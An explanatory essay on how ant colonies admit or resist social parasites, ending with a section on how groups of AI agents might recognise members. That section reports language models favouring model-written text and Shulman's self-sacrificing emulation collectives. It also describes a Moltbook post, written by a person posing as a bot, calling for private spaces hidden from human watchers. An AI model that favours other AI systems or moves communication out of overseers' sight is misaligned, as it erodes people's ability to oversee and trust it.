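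Parmentier and colleagues discuss two explanations for why ants fail to keep such guests out. The ants may not have evolved an effective defence yet, which biologists call evolutionary lag. Or the colony may lose more by defending itself than by tolerating the guest, which they call evolutionary equilibrium. The Jacobin cuckoo's hosts illustrate the second explanation. The cuckoo's egg is too large to throw out and too thick-shelled to puncture. A host could abandon the nest, but nesting later in the season is so risky that it loses less by raising the cuckoo.

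Fighting guests takes workers' time and energy. Some beetles release repellent or alarming chemicals when workers attack them, which can disrupt the nest. Workers that attack anything slightly unfamiliar will also sometimes attack their own nestmates.

### How strict should a worker be?

The odours of guests and nestmates can overlap, so a worker may mistakenly accept a guest or reject a nestmate. In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve published models of how animals should balance these two errors. He wrote them for recognition within a species, but *The action component of recognition systems* (Liebert and Starks, 2004) applies the same framework to recognition between species.

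Suppose a worker accepts every insect whose odour differs from the worker's template by at most t, the acceptance threshold. Let p be the share of guests among the insects it checks, c_r the loss from rejecting a nestmate, and c_a the loss from accepting a guest. The densities f_n(t) and f_g(t) describe how common a difference of t is among nestmates and among guests, respectively.

If the worker raises its threshold by a tiny amount, dt, it accepts a few more insects of both kinds. Accepting more nestmates saves the colony (1 − p) f_n(t) c_r dt. Accepting more guests costs it p f_g(t) c_a dt. Raising the threshold pays as long as the saving is larger than the cost, so the best threshold is the point where the two are equal:

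(1 − p) f_n(t) c_r = p f_g(t) c_a

An invented example shows what this means. Suppose nestmates differ from the template by 0.10 on average and guests by 0.25. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and accepting a guest costs ten times as much as rejecting a nestmate. The equation then gives

t = 0.175 + 0.0167 × ln[(1 − p) / 10p]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The best threshold depends heavily on how common guests are:

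| Share of guests (p) | Best threshold (t) | Guests accepted | Nestmates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.252 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.213 | 23% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.173 | 6% | 7% |

Guests are safer when they are rare. If one insect in a thousand is a guest, and rejecting a nestmate counts as 1 unit of harm and accepting a guest as 10, the best threshold is 0.252, which lets about half the guests pass. Over a thousand checks, this threshold leads to about 6 units of harm on average. The stricter threshold of 0.173 would stop most guests but also reject about 71 nestmates, bringing the total harm to about 72 units.

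Real guests may be even rarer. At Danoff-Burg's figure of around one guest per 5,000 ants, the best threshold in this example would rise to 0.279 and 72% of guests would pass, assuming that workers meet each guest as often as they meet any one ant.

The harm a guest does affects the threshold in the same way as how common it is. If accepting a guest did ten times as much harm, the threshold for p = 0.001 would fall to about 0.213, the same as for a guest that is ten times as common. Workers should therefore be stricter with more harmful guests, as they were with the rove beetles. But they can do this only if they can tell one kind of guest from another. Otherwise a common, harmful guest will make workers stricter with harmless ones too.

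The calculation covers a single check by one worker, but a guest in the nest meets many workers, and they may not all use the same threshold. *Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* cites experiments with weaver ants in which each worker reacted consistently to a given odour, but nestmates reacted differently from each other. If ten workers checked a guest independently, and each had a 51% chance of accepting it, the guest would get past all ten about once in 800 tries. Rarity therefore helps most in brief encounters, and a guest that lives among the workers needs a closer match or some other protection.

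### How well do the models predict behaviour?

*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cited Reeve's work. Only 45 used his models to make predictions. The results agreed with the predictions in about 80% of these, partly agreed in 11% and disagreed in 9%. In one study, for example, honeybees accepted both nestmates and strangers more often when nectar was plentiful, which is when robbery by other bees does less harm.

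This is good support for the general idea, but Reeve co-wrote the review, and researchers may be less likely to publish a failed prediction. Most of the tests also concerned how strictly animals guard against strangers of their own species, so they are weaker evidence about beetles and caterpillars.

One of the failures involved the paper wasp *Polistes biglumis*. Colonies that contain a socially parasitic wasp should become stricter, because their workers meet more outsiders, but they accepted more strangers and also rejected more nestmates. Changing the threshold should reduce one error while increasing the other, so the parasite may have disrupted the wasps' ability to recognise nestmates. Scharf and colleagues suggest adding this kind of manipulation to the models.

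### Changing the odour and killing the brood

Hosts can also evolve a different odour. Nash and colleagues' comparison of populations suggests that this protects ants from *P. alcon* caterpillars, at least until the local butterflies evolve a closer match. Biologists call this repeated adaptation and counter-adaptation an arms race.

A new odour has an advantage over a stricter threshold because it can reduce both kinds of error. In the invented example with p = 0.001, suppose the hosts' odour changes so that guests differ from the template by 0.30 instead of 0.25. At the new best threshold, workers accept 20% of guests instead of 51% and reject slightly fewer nestmates.

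This defence works best against guests that make their own odour, because a borrowed odour changes with the ants'. Von Beeren points out that when guests borrow their odour, selection should favour hosts that stop them from collecting it.

Ants can also resist after a parasite has taken control of the nest. *Enslaved ants* describes this in North American *Temnothorax* ants that live in the nests of a slave-making ant, *Protomognathus americanus*. In one young colony, host workers looked after the slave-maker's brood until the end of the pupal stage, then killed every slave-maker worker that emerged. In later laboratory studies of three host species, enslaved workers killed up to two thirds of the slave-makers' female brood.

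Losing even a few young workers could leave the slave-makers with far fewer raiders for the next summer. According to *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles*, a nest of these North American slave-makers contains only about five slave-maker workers on average, while a free host nest has around 50.

The benefit to the enslaved workers is less obvious. They can't return to their own colony by killing the brood, so the behaviour probably evolved because it helps their relatives. Any relatives living nearby may suffer fewer raids as a result. Testing this would require comparing raids around wild nests where enslaved workers kill many of the young with raids around those where they kill few.

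### A parasite that fights off raiders

*Megalomyrmex symmetochus* is a parasitic ant that lives in the fungus gardens of another ant, *Sericomyrmex amabilis*, and eats the fungus. Cossins reports in *From Parasites to Protectors* that the parasites also eat the hosts' brood and clip the wings of the hosts' virgin queens. A queen without wings can't fly off to start a new colony, so counting only the brood eaten would understate the harm. According to *Mutualistic interactions between ants and fungi*, the parasites rely on having too little scent for the hosts to notice.

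But the hosts have another enemy, the ant *Gnamptogenys hartmani*, which raids the nests of fungus-growing ants. *Chemically armed mercenary ants protect fungus-farming societies* (Adams, Liberti and colleagues, 2013) showed experimentally that the parasites protect their hosts from these raids with an alkaloid venom. When raiders arrive, the hosts retreat to the bottom of the nest while the parasites rush up to fight, according to ScienceNordic's *Ants in gladiatorial combat reveal unique collaboration*.

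A parasite colony stays with one host colony for life, so Adams and colleagues argue that it would harm itself by failing to defend its host. They compare the arrangement to sickle-cell anaemia. Two copies of the sickle-cell gene can cause serious illness, but a single copy protects against malaria. Similarly, the parasite is a lasting burden on the host colony but can protect it from something worse.

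Whether the hosts benefit overall depends on how often raiders come. As an invented example, suppose the parasites reduce the number of new queens a colony raises each year by 20%, but repel every raid. Without them, any raid destroys the colony before it can raise queens that year. A colony with parasites then produces 80% of the normal number of queens, while colonies without parasites average 100% × (1 − r), where r is the yearly chance of a raid. Hosts do better with the parasites if r is above 20%. The true break-even point would be lower, because a destroyed colony also loses all the queens it would have raised in later years.

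The hosts may also tolerate the parasites because fighting them is dangerous. A later study found that the parasites' weapons work against the hosts as well as the raiders, according to Ohio State University's *Why freeloader baby-eating ants are welcomed to the colony* (2018). Comparing regions with and without raiders could help show which explanation matters more. If hosts tolerate parasites mainly for protection, they should have evolved more resistance where there are no raiders. If they do so mainly because fighting is dangerous, they should be about equally tolerant in both regions.

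### A tapeworm that makes ants live longer

The tapeworm *Anomotaenia brevis* lives inside individual workers of the ant *Temnothorax nylanderi*, but the cost seems to fall on those workers' nestmates. Ant larvae become infected when workers feed them tapeworm eggs from woodpecker droppings. The tapeworm can mature only in a woodpecker, so a woodpecker has to eat the infected ant. Woodpeckers break open the acorns and sticks where the colonies live. Infected workers spend most of their time sitting on the brood pile and are less likely than others to flee when a woodpecker opens the nest.

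A longer-lived ant gives the tapeworm more time to reach a bird. Beros, Lenhart and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme lifespan extension in tapeworm-infected ant workers*, followed marked ants for three years in 57 laboratory colonies, about half of which contained infected workers. By the end, 52 of the 98 infected workers were still alive, but all the marked uninfected workers in the same colonies had died. Infected workers survived an average of 842 days during the study, compared with 296 for young uninfected workers and 254 for uninfected foragers. The true average for infected workers must be higher, since so many outlived the study.

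Uninfected workers with infected nestmates died at about 1.4 times the rate of workers in colonies without the tapeworm. The difference was clearest among foragers. The researchers did not infect colonies at random, so the affected colonies may already have been weaker. But the ants had plenty of food, and the two groups of colonies were similar in size.

Extra work may explain the uninfected workers' early deaths, because infected ants received more care than even the queen. However, the researchers found no sign of physical strain in the uninfected workers' weight, fat or metabolic rate. The infected ants' odour probably attracts the care, which they did not get by begging. Workers touched glass beads carrying hydrocarbons from infected nestmates more often than beads carrying hydrocarbons from healthy ones.

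The tapeworm may also make it easier for other intruders to get into the colony. Colonies with infected members are less aggressive overall, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Parasitic tapeworm influences the behavior and lifespan of uninfected members* (2015).

Blasi, Schwolow and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of infected workers' long lives by comparing their gene activity with that of queens and uninfected workers (*Cestode infection is linked to transcriptional shifts in neuropeptide signalling*). In the fat body, a tissue involved in metabolism and immunity, 111 genes were more active in both queens and infected workers than in uninfected workers. Only 37 were more active in both queens and uninfected workers than in infected workers. Some of the 111 are linked to ageing and stress resistance. An earlier study, *Parasite Presence Induces Gene Expression Changes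 in an Ant Host*, found only six genes more active in both queens and infected workers, but it used whole abdomens, which can hide changes in a single tissue.

Infected workers resemble queens only partly. They still had more in common with uninfected workers, sharing 318 genes that were more active in both than in queens. In the brain, they resembled queens very little. Many of their genes for signalling molecules were less active, including one linked to aggression, which may help explain why these ants do so little. The tapeworm's own signalling molecules did not resemble the ants', so it probably doesn't work by copying them. Infected workers are also probably older than their nestmates, which could account for some of the differences.

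The cost to the colony as a whole seems small. Queens in infected colonies lived as long as those in other colonies, and earlier fieldwork cited by Beros and colleagues found no drop in the number of young, although more of them were male. The ants would therefore gain little by evolving to reject infected workers. Rejecting them by odour would also be risky, because they smell much like the healthy young workers that care for the brood.

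## Leaving again: why many guests can no longer live alone

A guest that lives safely in a colony may be unable to live anywhere else. Biologists call it entrenchment when a lineage evolves a dependence on its host that it cannot easily reverse. Dozens of lineages of free-living rove beetles have become ant guests, but no lineage is known to have joined the social life of a colony and later gone back to living alone. Naragon and colleagues looked for the reason in *Sceptobius*, the beetle that stops making its own hydrocarbons and takes them from velvety tree ants.

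### How long the beetle lives without ants

The researchers kept *Sceptobius* in boxes of damp coconut fibre at 90 to 95% humidity. Beetles that shared a box with 12 workers survived for a long time. Those without ants died over 12 to 72 hours, and by then they had almost no hydrocarbons left.

To test whether the beetles were drying out, the researchers switched to dry air and also tested the free-living rove beetle *Dalotia* for comparison. Half of the normal *Dalotia* died within about 28 hours, but when the researchers blocked hydrocarbon production, as they had in *Platyusa*, half died within about 5 hours. A thin coat of ant hydrocarbons helped these beetles live somewhat longer. *Dalotia* has never depended on ants, so these results are good evidence that losing hydrocarbons is enough to kill a beetle of this kind quickly.

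*Sceptobius* that had just groomed ants lasted longer than the altered *Dalotia*, but half were dead within 12 hours. Humid air roughly doubled their survival, to about that of normal *Dalotia* in dry air. An extra coat of ant hydrocarbons also helped in both dry and humid air.

Drying is therefore a major cause of death, but perhaps not the only one, since isolated beetles died within three days even in very humid boxes. Some water still escapes through an insect's cuticle in humid air, but the beetles may also need something else from the ants. They are unlikely to have starved. Christina Kwapich, who studies ant guests at the University of Central Florida, told Bittel that a beetle would dry out much faster than it would starve.

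Taking hydrocarbons from ants doesn't always make a guest this dependent. The Malaysian silverfish survived for more than a week without ants and kept part of its hydrocarbon coat, whereas *Sceptobius* loses nearly all of its coat and cannot replace it.

### Why neither trait can change alone

Two traits keep *Sceptobius* in the colony. The adult makes no hydrocarbons, and it is strongly attracted to ants. Each trait could in principle revert to its earlier state, which gives four combinations:

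| Adult makes hydrocarbons? | Attracted to ants? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Lives in the colony, as *Sceptobius* does now |
| Yes | Yes | Smells wrong, and ants attack it |
| No | No | Gets no hydrocarbons from ants and dries out |
| Yes | No | Can live alone, as its ancestors did |

To live alone, a beetle would have to start making hydrocarbons again and lose its attraction to ants at the same time. If it only started making hydrocarbons, it would still climb onto ants, but its hydrocarbons would no longer match the colony's. If it only lost its attraction to ants, it would lose its only source of waterproofing.

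Geneticists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis. Epistasis means that the effect of one genetic change depends on another. In sign epistasis, whether a change helps or harms depends on whether the other is present, and "reciprocal" means that this is true of both changes.

An invented example shows why the pattern is hard to escape. Suppose each trait could revert through a single mutation, and each mutation arises independently in one beetle in a million. Both would arise together in about one beetle in a trillion. The two mutations could also arise in different beetles and combine through mating, but beetles with only one would usually die before passing it on.

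Nobody has bred a *Sceptobius* in which either trait has reverted, so the evidence is indirect. For the first trait, the evidence is that ants attacked beetles that had spent two hours with *Platyusa*, whose odour stood in for the beetle's own. For the second, it comes from separating beetles from ants. The second test is closer to an actual reversion, because a beetle that avoided ants would run out of hydrocarbons, as the separated beetles did.

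*Platyusa* still seems able to live without ants. It makes its own hydrocarbons, and the researchers reared it through its whole life cycle without ants. If its descendants lost their attraction to ants, the hydrocarbons would still waterproof them, and smelling a little like an ant would do them no harm. Yet collectors have found *Platyusa* only with velvety tree ants, both in eight years of fieldwork and in older records. Finding a guest only in or around ant nests therefore doesn't show that it can't live without ants.

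### How the trap could have arisen

If every step back toward living alone harms the beetle, it is hard to explain how its ancestors came to depend on ants. A free-living beetle that became attracted to ants would have smelled wrong to them, and one that stopped making hydrocarbons would have dried out. Naragon and colleagues propose that becoming attracted to ants was once less dangerous, and they illustrate the steps with the three beetles that live with velvety tree ants.

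First, a predator like *Platyusa* moved to the edge of the colony. It made chemicals that roughly matched the ants' own and a secretion that calmed workers. Next, like *Liometoxenus*, it began to rub against ants, perhaps after subduing them with another secretion. It picked up some of their hydrocarbons and made fewer of its own. Once most of its hydrocarbons came from the ants, a mutation that shut down production in adults did little harm and could spread by chance. Farming ants may have lost the ability to make arginine in a similar way, once their fungus supplied it.

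This is a plausible order of events, but the three beetles belong to separate lineages and none is the ancestor of another. Naragon and colleagues acknowledge that the actual history is lost. They also don't know which genetic changes produced either trait, and they have not studied how touch and gland secretions affect the way ants treat these beetles.

The proposed history also suggests how *Sceptobius* might escape. The argument that the beetle is trapped assumes that its other traits stay the same. If it evolved a secretion that stopped ants from attacking, it might survive making its own hydrocarbons again and later lose its attraction to ants. That would take more changes than the simple argument considers, but each might be harmless.

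### Do lost genes cause dependence or follow from it?

*Sceptobius* still has intact genes for making hydrocarbons and uses them before it joins the colony. Its entrenchment therefore does not fit an older explanation, that guests lose genes they no longer use and then cannot live alone. Many other rove beetles that live with ants have lost their eyes, wings or defensive gland, but the losses differ between lineages. Naragon and colleagues suspect that these losses came after the beetles had become dependent.

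Parasitic ants have lost many genes, and they did so quickly. Schrader, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Relaxed selection underlies genome erosion in socially parasitic ant species*, compared three inquilines with their leafcutter hosts. One was *Acromyrmex argentinus*, under its older name *Pseudoatta argentina*. The clearest losses were in the genes for odorant receptors, the proteins with which ants detect smells:

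| Parasite | Odorant receptor genes | Genes in its host | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A. insinuator* | 424 | 456 | 7% fewer |
| *A. charruanus* | 429 | 467 | 8% fewer |
| *A. argentinus* | 263 | 467 | 44% fewer |

These parasites separated from their hosts only about 1 to 2.5 million years ago. They leave foraging, nursing and defence to the host's workers, so a mutation that damages a gene for one of these tasks now does them little harm. They also live in small, often inbred populations, where harmful mutations can spread by chance. Their genomes show signs of weaker selection throughout, although selection has become stronger on some genes.

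All three species depend completely on their hosts, but two of them have lost few of these receptors. *A. charruanus* has gained more genes than it has lost since it split from *A. argentinus* about 1.6 million years ago. A species can therefore become dependent without extensive gene loss, and much of the loss in *A. argentinus* probably happened after it became dependent. Still, the number of lost genes doesn't show how much each one mattered, since losing one essential gene could make a parasite more dependent on its host than losing 200 others.

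Jongepier, Séguret and colleagues (2021), in *Convergent Loss of Chemoreceptors across Independent Origins of Slave-Making in Ants*, studied three species of slave-making ants whose ancestors took up the habit independently. Each had lost 25 to 30% of its odorant receptors and about half of its taste receptors. The taste receptors may have become useless once enslaved workers did the foraging.

The three slave-makers lost the same odorant receptor genes more often than decay alone would explain. All three had lost genes from 18 of the 307 groups of matching odorant receptor genes, compared with about 5 expected by chance. For taste receptors, the figure was 13 of 72 groups, close to the 10 or 11 expected.

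Some of the lost odorant receptors may have been harmful to a slave-maker. A receptor that helps an ant recognise nestmates could make it reject the foreign workers it needs. Another might detect the queen's signals that stop workers from laying eggs, and slave-maker workers often lay eggs. Losing such receptors would help the ants live by slave-making but make it harder for them to return to living without slaves. The overlap could also have arisen because slave-making made the same receptors useless in all three species.

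Jongepier and colleagues cannot tell whether gene loss or dependence came first, because the evidence disappeared with the genes. Gene loss could have helped to cause dependence in slave-makers, but the mechanism that keeps *Sceptobius* dependent doesn't require it. In either case, a lineage might have to regain each lost gene before it could live alone.

### Can a trapped guest change hosts?

A guest that can't live alone might still live with a different host. Collectors have found the beetle *Sceptobius lativentris* only with the velvety tree ant. But when Wagner, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Enforced specificity of an entrenched symbiosis*, put single beetles with other ants for two hours, the beetles groomed every species tested. They spent more than half the time on *Liometopum luctuosum*, a close relative of their host. They spent less time grooming ants whose lineages split from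 their host's about 95 to 100 million years ago. They ignored nearly all other insects, except the two beetles that smell like their host.

Grooming also gave the beetles the new ant's odour. After 24 hours with *L. luctuosum*, their hydrocarbons matched those of that species almost perfectly, and beetles that had joined its colonies survived there. Given a choice between live ants, the beetles slightly preferred their usual host. The preference disappeared when the ants were dead, so it probably came from how the live ants reacted.

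Most other ants reject the beetles, even though the beetles will accept them. The researchers had to obstruct the mandibles of distantly related ants so that the beetles could groom them safely. Ants with free mandibles killed most of the beetles within 30 minutes, because the beetles still smelled of their old host.

Distance is another barrier. *Sceptobius* cannot fly, so Wagner and colleagues built a zigzag maze, with a shortest path of about 4 metres, between two colonies of its usual host and kept the ants out. None of the 12 beetles got across, although many walked more than 100 metres, and most of those that died did so less than a metre from where they started. In the wild, beetles can travel along the ants' trails, which guide them and let them groom ants on the way. They also follow the trails of *L. luctuosum*, and in a choice test they took whichever species' trail was more concentrated.

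Switching succeeded when the new ants were close and similar. In one trial, the researchers released beetles among 20 ants of their usual host species and 250 *L. luctuosum*. The *L. luctuosum* killed all the other ants, but every beetle survived, took on the new odour and moved into the new colony.

Switching hosts seems to be rare in nature, if it happens at all. In the San Bernardino Mountains of California, the beetle's usual host and *L. luctuosum* nest within tens of metres of each other. Wagner and colleagues collected many beetles from the usual host's nests there but none from *L. luctuosum* nests. They also don't know whether the beetle could complete its life cycle with another ant, and a switch lasts only if the beetles' young survive too.

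A computer model suggests that a beetle might even switch to a very different ant species, though nobody has seen this happen. A beetle that has been alone for hours may have too little scent left for foreign workers to notice. If it met them before it dried out, it could groom one and survive.

Guests that change hosts can therefore stop depending on one ant species, but they still need ants. The beetle, for example, still has to groom ants every day to stay alive after a switch. A guest that has lost many genes can still take on new hosts. Of the three inquilines, *A. argentinus* has lost the most receptors, yet it is the only one known to have moved to additional hosts.

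### When the host declines

Smithsonian Magazine's *These Beetles Are Entirely Dependent on Ants for Survival* points out that a fully dependent species could easily die out with its host. It may even disappear first, while many host colonies are still alive.

A simple model that ecologists use for species living in scattered patches shows why. Let h be the share of nest sites that still have a host colony, and p the share that have both a colony and the guest. Guests die out in occupied nests at a rate e. They spread to colonies without guests at a rate c, which is higher when colonies are easier to reach. The guest population is stable when losses equal gains:

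e p = c p (h − p)

If any guests remain, this gives p = h − e/c. Suppose e/c is 0.2. When every site has a host colony, 80% of the colonies have guests. If half the colonies disappear, only 60% of the remaining colonies have guests. Once only a fifth of the colonies are left, the guest dies out.

The numbers are invented, and all colonies in the model are equally easy to reach. For *Sceptobius*, the links between colonies may matter as much as the number of colonies. A road that cut the ants' trails could keep beetles from reaching new nests even if it destroyed no nests.

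A guest may also contribute to its host's decline. *Sceptobius* eats the ants' eggs and larvae, so a population that grew too large could destroy the colony it needs. Joseph Parker, who led the research on these beetles, told Bittel that his team still wants to find out why they don't overrun their hosts.

Caltech's *Beetles Go Stealth Mode to Infiltrate Ant Societies* notes that the family trees of dependent species show repeated moves to new hosts, which let a lineage outlive its original host and split into new species. But these moves happen rarely, over millions of years, so they offer much less protection when a host declines within decades. The large blue butterfly, for example, died out in Britain even though other red ants were still carrying its caterpillars into their nests.

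## How groups of AI systems might tell members from outsiders

An AI collective is a group of AI systems, often copies of one model, that work together towards shared goals. It has no queen or brood, so it would resemble an ant colony only if its members put the group's aims ahead of their own survival, as worker ants do, and could recognise one another.

### Shulman's argument about copies

The argument that competition could produce such groups is older than today's AI systems. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) wrote about emulations, programs that would imitate a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

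Such a group would get more work out of the same computers. It could save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. It could test one saved version thoroughly for loyalty, then replace each working copy with a fresh one before experience changed its values. These methods all require emulations that don't resist deletion.

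Competition would then favour emulations willing to sacrifice themselves. Because copying is cheap, the number of emulations would grow until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. Suppose a self-concerned emulation earns 10 units an hour and a self-sacrificing one earns 20 on the same hardware. Groups of self-sacrificing emulations could bid the hardware's rent up towards 20, and self-concerned emulations could no longer afford to run.

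Shulman didn't think willing people would be hard to find. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and replaced by an exact copy elsewhere. A country could ban self-sacrificing groups, but it would risk falling behind countries that allowed them. So he expected these groups to predominate unless a global authority prevented it.

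### Hanson's objections

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that teams and firms often enforce shared values, while nations do so much less. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values drift apart, and finding and correcting the drift takes a lot of resources. Even perfectly shared values don't guarantee good coordination.

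Relying on short-lived copies of one version also has a drawback. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to combine what they learn in one mind. The version that is best on average may be worse at every job than the specialist for that job.

Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains. Before it was copied, an emulation could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer earn enough to support itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other groups, and extending those rights to copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

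These are strong objections to the idea that one superorganism would take over the world. They weaken the comparison with ants less, because ant colonies are also limited in size and fight their neighbours. Hanson himself expected workers in the same occupation to be copies of a single well-trained emulation, and to coordinate somewhat better as a result.

### What changes with trained models

Today's AI systems are language models trained on a huge amount of text, not emulations, and developers run many copies of each model. Operators routinely start a copy for one task and shut it down afterwards, without first finding a person who would accept this. A model might still pick up a tendency to avoid shutdown from human writing or from its training, but it doesn't start with an animal's drive to survive.

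Selection also works differently, because Shulman's emulations compete for wages to pay for their own hardware, whereas developers and customers decide which AI models to run. This is closer to breeding livestock than to natural selection, and it favours whatever the buyers want, which may or may not include loyalty to other copies. Hanson's point about specialists is also somewhat weaker here, because a developer can use records from many copies to train the next version.

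The biggest difference from ant colonies is in who belongs to the group. Two copies of the same model are more alike than any two ant sisters, but they can work for rival companies, with instructions to outbid each other. The comparison with a colony therefore works best for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) working for one operator on one project. Those agents could not identify a member just by recognising it as a copy of the same model, or as an AI system.

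### A preference for model-written text

In experiments reported in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025), language models favoured text that other models had written. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The models were given a list of features for each product, the full text without the abstract for each paper, and the title and year for each film. The same five models then had to recommend one of two items, one described by a person and the other by a model. They saw each pair twice, once in each order.

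Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing who had written each description. They saw only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the model's description.

| Writer | Item | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Papers | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Films | 58% | 70% |
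| GPT-3.5 | Products | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Papers | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 57% | 56% |

The human comparison matters because the models' descriptions might simply have been better, in which case people should have preferred them about as often as the models did. For products, people clearly preferred them less often, which is the best evidence of a bias. The gaps for papers and films are smaller, and six judges per category are too few to measure them well.

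Some models also tended to pick whichever text came first. GPT-4 did so in 73% of its film choices. Showing each pair in both orders balances this bias but also pulls the results towards 50%, so the models' real preference may be stronger than the results in the table.

Laurito and colleagues did not ask the models to identify who wrote each text. A model could favour a certain kind of prose without recognising its author.

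### Do models favour their own writing?

Because the same five models did both the writing and the choosing, the data can also show whether each one favoured itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices. The analysis treats the share of choices that a model's text wins as a sum:

share = average + writer's effect + chooser's effect + γ (only if writer and chooser are the same model)

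The writer's effect measures how attractive a model's text is to all choosers, and the chooser's effect measures how much a model favours model-written text in general. The remaining term, γ, measures a model's extra preference for its own text.

That extra preference was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To check whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as the writer's "self" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 gave a result at least as large. A true effect of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

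Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so the result is relevant to its business, but anyone can check the calculation against the public data. A more serious limit is that all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Żatuchin summarises other studies, whose results are mixed. Panickssery and colleagues studied three models and linked their preference for their own summaries to an ability to recognise them. Davidson and colleagues, and later Bai and colleagues, found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality and found that, of 20 models acting as judges, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Roytburg and colleagues found that only about half of the previously reported cases held up against a stricter baseline.

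Models that favour their own answers may do so for reasons other than recognising them. Wataoka and colleagues found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. When Chen and colleagues rewrote competing answers in one style, self-preference fell by a third to a half. Strong models may also prefer their own answers because those answers are right.

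One older experiment seems to show a much larger effect, though agreement with the content could produce it without any recognition of the author. Tan and colleagues gave four models questions with two background passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. Żatuchin calculates that the models favoured their own passages by about 15 points. They favoured passages from a sister model almost as much, and a model's own passage repeats the answer that model would already give.

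### Taste is not membership

In the *PNAS* data, all five models, including GPT-4 itself, chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time. This shared preference resembles ants' attraction to a beetle's gland secretion, which they lick although it comes from an outsider. Nothing in the data works like colony odour, which separates one colony from another of the same species.

A person can satisfy this taste for model-written text by asking a model to rewrite an advertisement. That would help the advertisement compete, but it would not make the person a member of the group. To test whether agents respond to membership or to style, researchers could give them a joint task that involves sharing information with partners. Some partners would belong to the group but write like people, and others would be outsiders who write like the group. If the agents trusted the outsiders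 more, they would be responding to style.

Labels may matter more than style. Chae and colleagues found that labelling an answer as the judge's own was enough to change its score. A group that relied on such labels would be even easier to enter, because anyone can write one.

### People posing as agents on Moltbook

People have already entered a network meant for AI agents. Moltbook, a forum that opened on January 28, 2026, invited agents to post and people only to watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model act on its owner's computer. Posts about machine consciousness and a new religion soon drew worldwide attention.

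The security firm Wiz then found that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, and people could post as agents directly. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Gal Nagli, who led the work, said he had used his own agent to register a million accounts.

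One of the most widely shared posts on Moltbook called for private spaces where people could not watch the bots. MIT Technology Review later found that a person posing as a bot had written it, according to Business Today (2026). Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook* describes a security professional who also posed as a bot and reported that the agents didn't seem to notice, though attempts to talk to them got silence or spam. Over 93% of comments on the site got no reply, so being ignored there is poor evidence that a disguise worked.

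It is harder to say how much of Moltbook was human. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated this from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt one at any time. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. Fairly even gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while uneven gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours give 1.16. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

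A 44-hour shutdown provided a test, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, far more than their overall share. This supports the idea that their owners were paying close attention. But an outage can distort the score. An account with fifty 4-hour gaps and one 48-hour gap would score about 1.25 if the long gap were counted.

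People can also influence a post without writing it. An owner disturbs an agent's posting rhythm by telling it to post right away, even if the agent writes every word. An agent that posts at regular intervals may still be following detailed orders. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that files written by people set the agents' personalities, beliefs and posting rules.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that Moltbook accounts had to solve a disguised arithmetic problem within five minutes to post, and were suspended after ten failures. A person can pass this test of ability by having a model solve the problem. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around the site's verification to run high-volume spam campaigns.

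### Credentials compared with odour

A group of AI agents can identify its members by cryptographic credentials instead of style, timing or puzzles. Ants have no close equivalent. In a common design, each agent has a secret number, called a private key, and a matching public key that others can see. The checker sends the agent a new random message. The agent uses its private key to compute a signature for that message, and the checker verifies the signature with the public key. An impostor can't pass a later check by replaying a recorded signature, because each check uses a different message.

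A cryptographic signature check avoids the trade-off ants face between accepting outsiders and rejecting nestmates. If the mathematics behind the keys is sound, a nearly correct key fails just as a random one does, so an outsider gains nothing by resembling a member.

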